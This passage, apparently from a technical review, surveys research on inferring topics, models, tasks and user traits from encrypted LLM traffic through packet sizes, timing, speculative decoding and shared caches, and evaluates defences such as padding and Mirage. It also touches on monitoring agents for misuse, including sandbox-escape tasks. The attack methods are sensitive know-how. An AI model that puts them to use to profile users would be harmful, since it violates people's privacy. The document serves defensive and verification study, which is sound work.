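The 2024 success rates predate the companies' changes to their services. NetEcho's results are more recent, but some don't apply to today's defaults either. Zhang and colleagues listed OpenAI's API as grouping tokens without filler. By November 2025, according to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI had added filler, and Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had also introduced protections. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt some of their size records from the readable output they received as customers, so their data may not reflect any filler in the encrypted messages.

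Padding leaves an observer with only the number of tokens that arrive together. In tests on GPT-4o, these counts were enough to identify the right topic out of ten in only 10–11% of cases, which is no better than guessing. On DeepSeek's API, they were enough to identify 73% of medical topics and 54% of legal ones. Padding alone may therefore protect some services much better than others.

The weakness in applications built on someone else's model is probably harder to remove, because each developer has to fix it separately. But a verifier's tap at the edge of the AI company's data centre usually wouldn't record the unprotected connection, which runs from the medical website to the user. The tap would record the answer on its way to the website, sent in groups and perhaps with filler. It would record the unprotected connection only if the website's servers were in the same data centre.

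On the other hand, a verifier with the prover's declarations would know much of what Zhang and colleagues assume about the source of the traffic, and could query any service that is open to the public. The observer in the main tests also knew whether the conversations were all about medicine or all about law, and had a list of the possible topics. Traffic from a general-purpose chatbot mixes many subjects. Zhang and colleagues came closest to such a mixture in a test that combined their two fields, but that test measured only how well the system identified the topic.

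## Experiments that identify topics, models and tasks

Sorting encrypted traffic into categories is easier than recovering its text, and is often enough. A government may only want to know whether someone asked about a particular subject, and a verifier may only need to know which model produced an answer, or whether a group of chips was training a model or running one. Researchers call this sorting *fingerprinting* because it identifies a topic, model or task from its typical traffic pattern.

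In nearly all the studies, researchers create traffic whose category they know, record the packets, and train a *classifier*, a program that learns which patterns belong to which category. They then test it on recordings not used in training. The best classifiers are right more than 90% of the time, but accuracy depends heavily on how many categories the test had, how much they differed, and how common each one was.

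### One topic among thousands of other questions

In Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models on live commercial services. Their target topic was whether money laundering is legal. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it a no-no to launder money?", and sent each version to each model 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, once each. They inserted extra spaces at random places in every question to stop the provider from saving time by reusing stored work. This produced up to 21,716 recordings per model, each a list of message sizes and the times between messages.

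They trained three kinds of classifier, one based on decision trees and two on neural networks. To check that the classifiers had not just memorised particular wordings, they kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training and used them only in the test.

They scored the classifiers by the *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC). *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic. *Recall* is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A strict classifier flags only the clearest cases, so it has high precision and low recall, and a lenient one usually has the reverse. Plotting precision P against recall R for every level of strictness gives a curve, and the score is the area under it:

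AUPRC = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that guesses at random scores the topic's share of the test data, which McDonald and Bar Or put at about 50%.

The paper reports that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its detailed results show 13 models at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. The top group included models from Mistral, DeepSeek, xAI, OpenAI and Alibaba, and Mistral Large scored 100% after rounding. The least exposed were two Amazon models (71% and 78%), Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 (77%) and three Google Gemini models (82–84%).

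Message sizes were generally more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, a classifier that used only sizes scored 100%, while one that used only timing scored at most 64%. Timing mattered more where sizes were less informative. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, classifiers scored 83% with timing alone and 82% with sizes alone.

The topic was very narrow, which probably made it easier to identify. The 100 versions of the question ask almost the same thing, so the answers were presumably alike too. McDonald and Bar Or did not test a subject as broad as political dissent, which covers thousands of questions with little in common. The unrelated questions, such as one about where the most rainbows occur and one about coding bootcamps, were also easy to tell apart from the target. A question about the penalties for tax fraud would be a harder test, because its answer might look much like an answer about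 money laundering.

The recordings also predate the protections that several providers added in the second half of 2025. McDonald and Bar Or tested such protections and found that these lowered the scores but did not remove the leak.

### When the topic is rare

Almost half the conversations in these recordings were about money laundering. On a real network hardly any would be, so a method that scores well on the recordings could still produce mostly false alarms there.

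Suppose a million conversations cross a link and one in 10,000 is about the topic. That makes 100 conversations to find among 999,900 others. If the classifier has recall R and wrongly flags a share F of the other conversations, then

precision = 100R / (100R + 999,900F)

Even a tiny F matters, because it applies to nearly a million conversations. McDonald and Bar Or projected each model's precision at almost exactly this ratio, using whichever classifier did best. Converted into numbers of conversations, the results for three models look like this:

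| Model | AUPRC | On-topic conversations found, out of 100 | Other conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 50 | 0 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 20 | 0 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 50 | about 430 |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft's cloud) | 90.1% | 5 | about 450 |
| GPT-4o (Microsoft's cloud) | 90.1% | 50 | about 25,000 |

Even with an AUPRC of 90%, an observer who used that classifier to find half the relevant conversations would wrongly flag about 500 others for each one found. The observer would therefore learn almost nothing about any one person from a flag, but the list could still harm people if a government used it to decide whom to watch more closely.

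The strong results are less certain than they look, because the test was probably small. For o1-mini and three other models, the projected precision at 50% recall is exactly 10.5%, which corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,343 unrelated questions. That is a fifth of the 11,716 unrelated questions, so the test probably contained about 2,343 of them. A precision of 100% would then mean that the classifier wrongly flagged none of them. But a classifier with no false alarms in a test of that size could still have a true false alarm rate of up to about 1 in 780, at the 95% confidence level, or almost 1,300 false alarms in a million conversations. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether the first row of the table describes a nearly perfect surveillance tool or one that is wrong about most of the people it flags. McDonald and Bar Or warn that they extrapolated these figures and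 advise reading them conservatively.

A determined observer could do better than the table suggests. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 recordings of GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, the weak case in the table, and all three classifiers kept improving as the training set grew. Watching the same person for longer would also help, because repeated flags are less likely than a single flag to be chance errors. An eavesdropper in a café can rarely do this, but a verifier that kept years of traffic metadata could, if it had a way to link conversations to the same user.

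### Which model produced the answer

A verifier might be able to use traffic fingerprinting to check an operator's declaration that a cluster runs a particular approved model.

In their September 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues tested this on the 60,000 exchanges they had recorded with their ten self-hosted models. The classifier had to identify which model had answered questions that were not in the classifier's training data. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the share of each model's answers that the classifier identified correctly, averaged over the ten models. Guessing would score 10%. The paper reports 97.7% in its summary and 95.7% in its detailed analysis.

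The detailed analysis also shows which features of the traffic identify a model. The researchers computed 168 measurements for each recording and sorted them into six groups. They trained one classifier on each group alone, and another on everything except that group:

| Measurements | Accuracy with this group alone | Accuracy without this group |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
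| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rates | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

A *burst* is a run of consecutive packets travelling in the same direction. The burst measurements cover the number of bursts, the bytes in each, their durations and the gaps between them. They describe how a service divides an answer into messages, and they identify the model almost as well as all the measurements together. Total volume and direction identify it much less often because they depend more on the question. A verifier that kept only daily totals would therefore learn very little about which model was running.

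Pouryousef and colleagues checked this without relying on a classifier. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. They estimate that the bytes in each burst of the answer provide 3.02 of those bits.

It is less clear which part of the system produces the fingerprint. The classifier could almost always tell apart two models built on the same base model, one of which had extra training in scientific reasoning, but it more often confused two models with different designs. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that it recognises the whole deployed system, including the software that sends the answers, rather than the model's architecture. The size of the smallest burst in an answer supports this, because it hardly varied for any one model and took eight different values across the ten models. Fixed formatting in the service's messages, such as a label of a certain length,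 would produce this pattern.

A verifier, unlike an eavesdropper, needs to know whether the identifying traffic patterns come from the model or its packaging, because an operator could change the packaging without changing the model. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test whether an operator could make one model's traffic look like another's.

The benchmark was also easier than monitoring a real link because the researchers had already separated the exchanges, the models were small (roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters), and the closed list of possible models was short. When the researchers lengthened the list from 5 models to 20, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92.2%. With a simpler set of 35 measurements, it fell from 76% to 49%. Rewording the questions or changing the models' settings also lowered accuracy, though it stayed well above chance.

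*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from commercial services that a model can be identified mainly by the time between tokens, which depends on the model's size and design and on the hardware it runs on. The researchers also had a kind of verification in mind, in which a customer who pays for an expensive model checks that a reseller is not secretly supplying a cheaper one.

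They first measured 16 small models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. When they recorded the gaps on the same machine as the model, each model had a distinct profile, and larger models were generally slower. Distance blurred the profiles, as the averages and typical variation (standard deviation) for two of the models show:

| Where they recorded the gaps | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) |
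|---|---|---|
| Same machine | 2.9 ms (±0.4) | 9.9 ms (±0.7) |
| Same local network | 3.2 ms (±5.7) | 10.3 ms (±6.9) |
| Internet, Qatar to Sweden | 57 ms (±101) | 176 ms (±306) |

Over the internet, simple statistics no longer separated the models reliably. A neural network trained on 36 measurements of timing and size still recognised most of them, though it often confused closely related ones. It also recognised most of ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral in traffic recorded on a different day from its training data. It mainly confused GPT-4o and GPT-4 with each other.

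A verifier's tap would be much closer to the model than an eavesdropper's, so it would probably record a clearer fingerprint. But the same models ran roughly ten times slower on an ordinary processor than on a graphics chip, so a fingerprint is valid only for the hardware it was recorded on. A verifier would need new reference recordings whenever the operator changed chips, and would probably have to rely on the operator to help make them.

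### The same traffic reveals the type of question

In the September 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the traffic recordings that identified the model also revealed something about the user. The model affects how a service divides and sends an answer, and the question affects how long the answer is and how it unfolds.

To test the second effect, they kept the model fixed and sorted conversations into six types: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and requests meant to provoke misbehaviour. They trained a separate classifier for each of the ten models on 48 of the 60 questions and tested it on the other 12. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

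Part of the signal came from the length of the request. A request for a summary includes the text to be summarised, so the typical one was 1,388 bytes long, while typical requests of other types were between 78 and 283 bytes. Request size alone gave 52% accuracy. Because users can easily change the length of a question, the researchers also tested the answers on their own and got 67%, although the paper's summary gives a higher average of 76.7%. Summaries were the easiest to recognise, at 80%, and code was the hardest, at 53%, mainly because the classifier misclassified it as mathematics.

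These types are broad, and knowing that someone asked for code is much less intrusive than knowing that they asked about money laundering. The result also rests on only ten questions of each type, so the classifiers may have learned features specific to those questions. Accuracy also varied considerably between models.

A verifier can't easily avoid this leak by choosing what to record, because a log detailed enough to check which model answered would also contain information about what the user wanted. Packet sizes and timing contributed most to identifying the type of question. Packet sizes were also among the most useful features for identifying the model, and the burst measurements that identified it almost perfectly are summaries of sizes and times.

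Coarser records leak less about both the type of question and the model, though not equally. The type of question was identified from the total volume of the answer 37% of the time, a little over twice the rate of guessing. The model was identified from total volume and direction 30% of the time, three times the rate of guessing. These figures are not strictly comparable because the tests used different measurements and different numbers of categories. A log of totals would be of little use for checking a model and would still reveal some information about users.

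### What agents reveal about tasks and people

An AI agent works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search or a program that runs code, and each step leaves traces in the network traffic. A search produces a pause and then a summary, while making an image produces a short description, a wait and a large download. Protections designed for chat do not hide these patterns, because padding a token hides the length of a word but not a 20-second pause followed by a large file.

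Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested a system called AgentPrint on custom versions of ChatGPT, which users build for particular purposes and share. AgentPrint counts the packets and bytes in each short slice of time and gives the results to a neural network. It was 94% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of activity an agent was performing. It also identified which of 50 agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

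These results are for a closed world, in which the user can only be using one of those 50 agents. The researchers also tested an open world, in which the user might be using an agent the system had never seen, and the typical score stayed above 0.80. This test is more realistic than most studies attempt, but it is still far from the real setting, because users had created 755,297 custom versions of ChatGPT by October 2024. With so many alternatives, as with rare topics, even a low rate of false alarms could produce more wrong identifications than right ones.

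The researchers also made the agents easier to identify by writing questions that would make each one use its special functions. An email-writing agent that gets a casual question about health replies in text, like any chatbot, so many everyday conversations would leave a weaker fingerprint.

An observer who identified the agents a person used over time could then profile that person. Zhang, Deng and colleagues simulated 3,306 users in 551 occupations that make relatively heavy use of AI and tried to infer each user's occupational group from the agents they used. The right group was among the top three guesses, out of 12 groups, 74% of the time. Across all 923 occupations in their database, this fell to 59%. For 49 real people, who told the researchers which agents they preferred, it was 69%. Choosing three groups at random would succeed about a quarter of the time if the groups were equally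 common, so the traffic gave a real but vague indication of someone's work.

Research agents can reveal more personal details. Jeong and colleagues used only the addresses an agent visited and the times of the visits. By combining several sessions from the same user, they recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits with high accuracy. Their personas were partly synthetic, so the figure may not hold for real people. A verifier could obtain this kind of data if agents ran inside a monitored data centre and a tap at its edge recorded which websites they contacted.

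Encrypted traffic can also reveal what a team of agents is working on. Pouryousef and colleagues had teams of two to five agents work on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning, bargaining and fixing software bugs. An observer tried to identify the task from the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, without seeing the messages the agents sent each other. The paper's summary reports an accuracy of up to 90.7%, and its detailed results are 85% for teams whose agents talked directly to one another and 86% for teams that a central planner coordinated. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

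When the researchers removed all information about packet sizes and volume, accuracy was still 54% and 59%, so timing alone revealed a good deal. The traffic of a single agent was enough for 67% accuracy in teams without a planner and 78% in teams with one. But a classifier trained on one way of organising the team and tested on the other was right only 52% of the time, compared with 83% when the organisation stayed the same. An observer would probably have to know how a company organises its agents to match the best results. Every agent also used the same small model, with 3 billion parameters.

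### Telling training from inference and misuse from ordinary work

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a way of sorting workloads that would be useful to governments. The open question was whether the data that cloud companies already collect could reveal training runs above a threshold, or the use of a finished model for malicious hacking, while protecting customers' privacy. Later work suggests that detecting such training runs is much easier than detecting malicious hacking.

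In *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues used network metadata to distinguish training from inference with 100% accuracy. Their classifier used the amount of data the machines exchanged, the transfer speed, the ratio of uploads to downloads, and the delay. When it detected training, a second classifier identified which of four stages the training had reached, with 96% accuracy. Most of the errors came from confusing the model download stage with the model evaluation stage.

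The experiment was tiny, with one small computer acting as a server and two others training models for it. This set-up is called *federated learning*, in which machines send updates to a shared model without sharing their data. The models being trained classified images and recognised human movement, but for inference the researchers used a different model, which detects objects in pictures. The traffic classifier may therefore have learned to tell the applications apart instead of distinguishing training from inference.

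Even so, the result is plausible for large systems, because training generates much more traffic than inference. Most of this traffic stays inside the data centre, so a verifier would have to measure it between servers, not at the edge. Fairly coarse measurements could be enough. A record that a group of machines exchanged 100 terabytes in an hour does not reveal what any user asked. Telling training from inference therefore requires much less intrusive records than identifying a model.

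Such a check could use measurements of a chip's electric current instead of network traffic. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current of AI chips with a sensor coil. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. This method doesn't read users' packets, but it could still expose private data. The sensor took ten million readings a second, and Harack and colleagues warned that only 1,000 power readings a second can expose the data a chip is processing. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal changes fewer than about 20,000 times a second, so a slower sensor might work, but it would probably still need to take far more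 than 1,000 readings a second.

Misuse is harder to detect. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of agent traffic for organisations that want to check what AI agents do on their networks without reading private content. It contains 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, three of which are forms of cyberattack. The researchers tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods and hid the network addresses so that the methods could not rely on them.

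All 13 methods classified runs as harmless or malicious with more than 90% accuracy. But 189 of the 209 runs in the test were harmless, so a method that called every run harmless would also have scored 90%. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half the malicious runs. One of the better methods caught 85% of the malicious runs and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones, which would again produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare.

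The methods' success depended on the type of attack. Four of them caught nearly every attempt to break into a website, which involves distinctive scanning and probing. The same four caught none of the attempts to write malicious code or escape a restricted environment. On the network, writing malicious code looks much like writing ordinary code.

Li and colleagues also sorted all runs into five general kinds of work, correctly at most 73% of the time, and identified single steps correctly at most 46% of the time. These scores are well below those of the earlier studies, perhaps because the collection is more varied and many of its tasks resemble each other. The traffic still carries information about what people do with their agents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the same methods to infer private activities.

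*Detecting Shadow AI* raises a related objection to organisations using traffic analysis. The method needs a recording point on the network and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider, and it gives only a probable answer that does not identify a particular user or program. It also infers topics, which brings it close to the content that such a tool is supposed to leave alone. For a verifier, the balance between useful evidence and lost privacy is worst where a rule concerns what people do with a model. For example, a rule against writing malicious code depends on the content of the code, which the traffic largely hides. The general subject and type of work are easier to infer, but the rule does not concern them.

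## Experiments that use response timing

Adding filler to streamed tokens can hide their length but not when they arrive. The time between tokens depends partly on the model and its hardware, and Alhazbi and colleagues used these timings to tell models apart. The timings also depend on the text, because many services now generate predictable passages faster than unpredictable ones.

In the money-laundering tests by McDonald and Bar Or, classifiers typically scored about 70% with timing alone and 93–97% with sizes alone. But when a service pads its messages to hide their sizes, timing may be most of the information an observer still has.

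### Why predictable text arrives faster

A language model has to finish one token before it can start the next. Checking tokens that something else has proposed is much quicker, because the model can check several at once in about the time it needs to produce one. *Speculative decoding* uses this to speed up answers:

1. A fast method, often a much smaller model, guesses the next few tokens.
2. The main model checks all the guesses together.
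3. It accepts them up to the first one it disagrees with, and puts its own token there instead.
4. The process starts again from that point.

Suppose an answer so far reads "The capital of Portugal is", and the small model predicts "Lisbon, a city on". The main model accepts "Lisbon", the comma and "a", but replaces "city" with "hilly", so this step produces four tokens. If the small model had got the first token wrong, the step would have produced only one.

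A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If the main model accepts each guess with probability a, and the fast method makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per step is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With five guesses, a step produces an average of 4.7 tokens when the main model accepts 90% of guesses and 2.0 when it accepts half. Each step takes about the same time, so the more predictable text arrives more than twice as fast. In a real answer, the acceptance rate changes from phrase to phrase, which changes the timing of the tokens.

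The way the service sends tokens also affects what an observer sees. If it sends each token separately, the accepted tokens arrive in a cluster, followed by a pause. If it sends one message per step, the gaps stay fairly even and the message size shows how many tokens the step produced.

Carlini and Nasr (2024) point out in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that lower-precision arithmetic speeds up all tokens alike, so the speedup reveals nothing about the text. Speculative decoding and methods that skip part of the computation for easy tokens do reveal something about it.

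### What passive observers learned

Carlini and Nasr first ran models on their own server with five publicly available speed-up methods. Their observer recorded only when each encrypted packet arrived. The user asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers, and the researchers cut every answer off at 150 tokens so that its length could not give it away. After learning from recordings of both requests, the observer told them apart almost every time, whichever method the server used. This shows that response timing can leak information, but few texts are as predictable as consecutive numbers.

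A harder test used conversations about either medical advice or coding. A second model played the user and continued each conversation for eight more rounds. The observer identified the right topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the speed-up method, compared with 50% for guessing. The topic was easier to identify in longer conversations.

The researchers then tested commercial services, where they could measure response times but could not see which methods OpenAI used. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long on easy requests as on hard ones. Preview versions released the following winter were about 10% faster on easy requests, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast.

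| Service | What the observer tried to identify | Signal | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Ordered or random numbers | Timing | 94.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | One of two requests | Timing | 60% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | One of two requests | Timing and sizes | 100% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website | Medical or programming question | Timing and sizes | 79–82% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website | Language of the answer, out of ten | Timing and sizes | 48–49% | 10% |

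Only two of these results come from timing alone. Claude's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which disrupted the timing pattern. Each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting, so the researchers could work out from a packet's size how many tokens it held and correct the timings. Adding enough filler to the packets would have prevented this correction. The ChatGPT topic test used only 40 different questions, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those questions as much as the two topics.

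Carlini and Nasr trained timing classifiers on one day and tested them over the following month. The classifiers for Claude kept working, while those for GPT-4 gradually got worse. The one for GPT-3.5 suddenly became no better than guessing after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

### What active probing adds

The most alarming results in the same paper come from an active attacker. Carlini and Nasr imagine a company that builds a service on someone else's model. The company can add text to a user's message and make the user's device send it again, but it sees neither the message nor the answer. It measures only how long the model takes to respond.

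With this much control, the attacker can combine many measurements of the same hidden text. On the researchers' own systems, an attacker using 100 differently worded additions could identify with perfect accuracy which of 1,000 known questions the user had asked. In another test, the prompt contained a secret number. The attacker added a question about its first digit that the large model usually answered correctly and the small one did not, and could then tell from the speed of the reply whether a guess was right. The best wording worked 97% of the time. The paper's abstract refers to phone and credit card numbers, but this experiment used numbers from 1 to 1,000.

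A network tap that only copies traffic cannot add a question to a user's message or make the user's device resend it.

### Counting the tokens in each step

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) studied how much speculative decoding reveals to an observer who can also see packet sizes. They imagined a medical chatbot that answers a fixed list of 50 questions, such as what causes a stroke or what the symptoms of shingles are. They recorded the answers to each question up to 30 times, trained a classifier on the patterns, and tested it on new recordings.

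The study covered four versions of speculative decoding, which differ in how they guess upcoming words. The table gives the study's main results at two settings of the model's *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Method | Where the guesses come from | Correct at temperature 0.3 | Correct at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
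| REST | A store of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences the model has already generated | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The main model's own internal calculations | 77.6% | 24% |

At a higher temperature, the model answers the same question in more varied ways, so the patterns repeat less closely. REST was the exception because its guesses were right more often and its patterns were more stable.

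These figures also appear in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a February 2026 post on the blog Schneier on Security that reprints the abstracts of this study, Carlini and Nasr's study, and Whisper Leak. This study's abstract does not include the results for an observer who did not know the exact questions. When the researchers reworded the questions, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 19% for LADE. They also trained the classifier on a separate list of common diseases and counted a guess as correct if the guessed disease shared symptoms with the real one. The classifier was right 23–36% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick from the list. An observer could still learn something about a patient's illness, but most guesses would be wrong.

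The study differs from timing attacks because its main signal is the number of tokens in each step, which shows in the packet sizes. The September 2026 survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* makes the same distinction.

Wei and colleagues tested timing separately, on a server more than 1,500 miles from the user. The server sent each token in its own packet, as ChatGPT did. With EAGLE at the lower temperature, timing alone identified 14.4% of the questions, while packet sizes identified 77.6%. When they simulated a busy server, the share identified from timing fell to 6.4%, while the share identified from packet sizes did not change. These results do not contradict Carlini and Nasr's, because fifty medical questions are much harder to tell apart than two broad topics. The low accuracy does suggest that timing alone is a poor way to find out exactly what someone asked.

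Padding every token to the same length didn't remove the leak, because a message with three tokens was still larger than a message with one. At the lower temperature, the classifier remained about 80% accurate for BiLD and 40–50% accurate for LADE.

### How long the whole answer takes

A service can avoid these patterns by sending its answer all at once, but the user's wait still shows roughly how long the answer was. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, studied what can be learned from this. A model needs about the same time for each token, so the total time T grows with the number of tokens n:

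T ∝ n

On the researchers' own machine, the correlation between the two was at least 0.987, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. For GPT-4o, which they accessed over the internet, it was only 0.370. The researchers suspect that speculative decoding, other speed-ups and the load from other customers weakened the correlation.

The number of tokens can reveal which language someone is translating into, because models split some languages into many more tokens than others. In Tower, one of the translation models in the study, Korean needed about twice as many tokens as other languages. The observer divided the size of the encrypted answer by the response time to estimate how much text each token carried. The observer also compared the size of the answer with the size of the original text, because the same sentence takes more bytes in some languages than in others.

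Using 50 requests from the same user, the observer identified the target language with an average precision of 76–83% across three translation models. Guesses of Chinese and Russian were always correct, but guesses of Spanish for Tower were correct only 52% of the time because related languages are hard to tell apart. Results were much weaker with fewer requests. Even an observer who knew the exact token counts was right only 48% of the time after a single request to Tower, compared with 82.5% after 50. The target language reveals less than the content of a conversation, but it can indicate a person's nationality or ethnicity.

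The same idea works when a model sorts texts into two categories and explains its choice. If it tends to give longer explanations for one category, a longer wait suggests that category. In a test on GPT-4o over the internet, the observer identified the category correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That result depended on favourable conditions. The instructions to the model included examples that exaggerated the difference in length. Without them, the observer scored only 63–67% on another model, Gemma 2, even with exact token counts. During the test, the observer also sent their own requests to GPT-4o to estimate how busy the service was. In both kinds of experiment, the observer knew the user's task in advance, and the researchers' own servers handled one request at a time, which busy commercial servers don't.

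### Why attacks on shared caches are different

Some timing attacks don't involve observing anyone else's traffic. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks based on the time a model takes to generate text from attacks based on its *cache*, a store of work that the service can reuse.

A model has to process the whole request before it answers. If two requests begin with exactly the same words, a service can cache its work on that opening and reuse it, so the second answer starts sooner. When customers share a cache, an attacker can guess what another customer wrote, send the guess, and time the reply. A quick start suggests that the guess matches. Each reply reveals very little, so the attacker usually has to send many guesses.

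*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a defence that exploits this need for repetition. The system counts the different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, the second new continuation in quick succession triggers a delay. Later replies then start as slowly as if nothing useful were cached, though the chips still reuse the stored work.

Yan and Zhang tested the system against three published attacks. On a model with 14 billion parameters, the attacks succeeded in 92%, 69% and 59% of cases without protection, and in at most 0.4% with it. With protection, the answer to a user's first request about a sensitive document started after 150 milliseconds, compared with 149 without it, while answers to requests during an attack started after 418 milliseconds. Giving each customer a separate cache also stopped the attacks, but it made ordinary answers from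 that model start about 45% later.

A verifier's tap would not make these attacks easier, because the attacker learns from replies to its own requests. A government that wanted to try such an attack would need an account with the service, which anyone can usually open. Mirage would do little against a tap, because it reacts to repeated guesses and an observer who only records traffic doesn't make any. Yan and Zhang also say that their system does not try to hide the number of tokens in an answer.

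### Which results apply to a verifier's tap

Carlini and Nasr's passive tests of topic and language put the observer in the position closest to that of a tap before the gateway. The observer needed packet times, sometimes packet sizes, and example recordings from the same service. A verifier could get all of these, but would have to separate the conversations before applying the tests.

Very precise timestamps would probably help less than expected. Traditional timing attacks may have to detect differences of a few microseconds, but a language model often takes a noticeable fraction of a second to generate each token, so an ordinary clock is accurate enough. Variation in the time between tokens is a bigger problem. In Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie's measurements of GPT-4o, the time per token varied more than twofold, while network delay varied by only about 30%, so most of the noise came from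 the servers. A tap next to the servers would avoid internet delays but would still record this noise. Traffic from other users might help a verifier estimate how busy the servers were, but none of these experiments tested this.

The patterns also go out of date. Someone searching an archive years later would need example recordings from the archive's period, because a classifier trained on current traffic might do no better than guessing on old traffic.

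The translation test, one of the experiments on total length, needed only the size of each request, the size of its answer and the time between them. A log of just these three numbers would look much less intrusive than a record of every packet, but it could still show which language a person was translating into. To work this out, the verifier would have to know that the traffic came from a translation service and link dozens of requests to the same user. That may be possible for a specialised service, but it would be harder on a link that carries a general chatbot's traffic, where translations mix with every other kind of request.

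A verifier that receives only hashes, as in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, could also get some timing information. If the device sent a hash for each small piece of an answer as it passed, the arrival times would reflect the timing of the tokens, unless the gateway changed the timing of the traffic first.

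## Padding, batching and other protections in tests and in use

A service can make its traffic less revealing by changing the size, number or timing of the messages it sends. Each change adds traffic or delay. Researchers have measured the benefit mostly by repeating an attack on the altered traffic and checking how much worse the attack performed.

### Random filler

Cloudflare's 2024 fix added a field called "p" to every streamed message and put a string of random length in it. Cloudflare published an example answer about Portugal. Counting the characters in each token and its filler gives these totals:

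| Token | Characters, with the leading space | Filler characters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| portugal | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| is | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| a | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| southern | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| European | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| country | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| located | 8 | 35 | 43 |

The two longest words are now in two of the three smallest messages. Cloudflare put the padding in a separate field instead of adding spaces to the tokens, so customers did not have to change their software.

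Filler hides the length of one token much better than the length of a whole answer. Suppose each token's filler is equally likely to have any length from 0 to 48 characters. Its length then typically varies by about 14 characters, three times the length of an average token. Over a long answer, short and long fillers partly cancel out. After 400 tokens, the total filler varies by only about 280 characters, while the answer has about 1,800. An observer can no longer work out the length of each token but can still tell a short answer from a long one. Random filler also leaves the number and timing of the messages unchanged.

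McDonald and Bar Or tested filler as a protection on GPT-4o mini, running on Microsoft's cloud. They recorded answers with and without filler over the same period and trained a classifier on message sizes and times. With filler, the classifier's AUPRC (a score that combines precision and recall) fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. They think the remaining leak comes from timing and from the accumulated size of the messages. The drop is only a rough measure of the filler's effect, because the same type of classifier had scored 91.3% on this service without filler in their main experiment. The two scores without filler differ by 6.2 points, which is more than the 4.6-point drop.

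The protection depends heavily on the amount of filler. In an appendix to their study of speculative decoding, Wei and colleagues varied it and again tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table gives the results for two of the four decoding methods, and the figures in brackets show how much the bytes used for tokens grew.

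| Filler | LADE: questions identified | REST: questions identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% |
| Random, up to 6 bytes | 25.6% (1.5×) | 90.4% (1.9×) |
| Random, up to 12 bytes | 13.6% (2×) | 75.6% (2.8×) |
| Random, up to 24 bytes | 8.4% (3.1×) | 48% (4.6×) |
| Random, up to 48 bytes | 3.6% (5.1×) | 27.2% (8.2×) |
| Every message filled to 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2% |

Padding every message to the same size worked best, reducing the accuracy of both methods almost to chance. The service has to pad the whole message, because padding each token separately still reveals how many tokens the message contains.

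Padding messages to equal size increased the token bytes by up to 230 times, but that figure excludes the formatting around each token, which Cankaya and colleagues put at about 200 bytes. With the formatting included, each message becomes five or six times as large, and an answer of 1,000 tokens grows from about 200 kilobytes to about a megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs. The timing of equal-sized messages still reveals information.

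### Several tokens in one message

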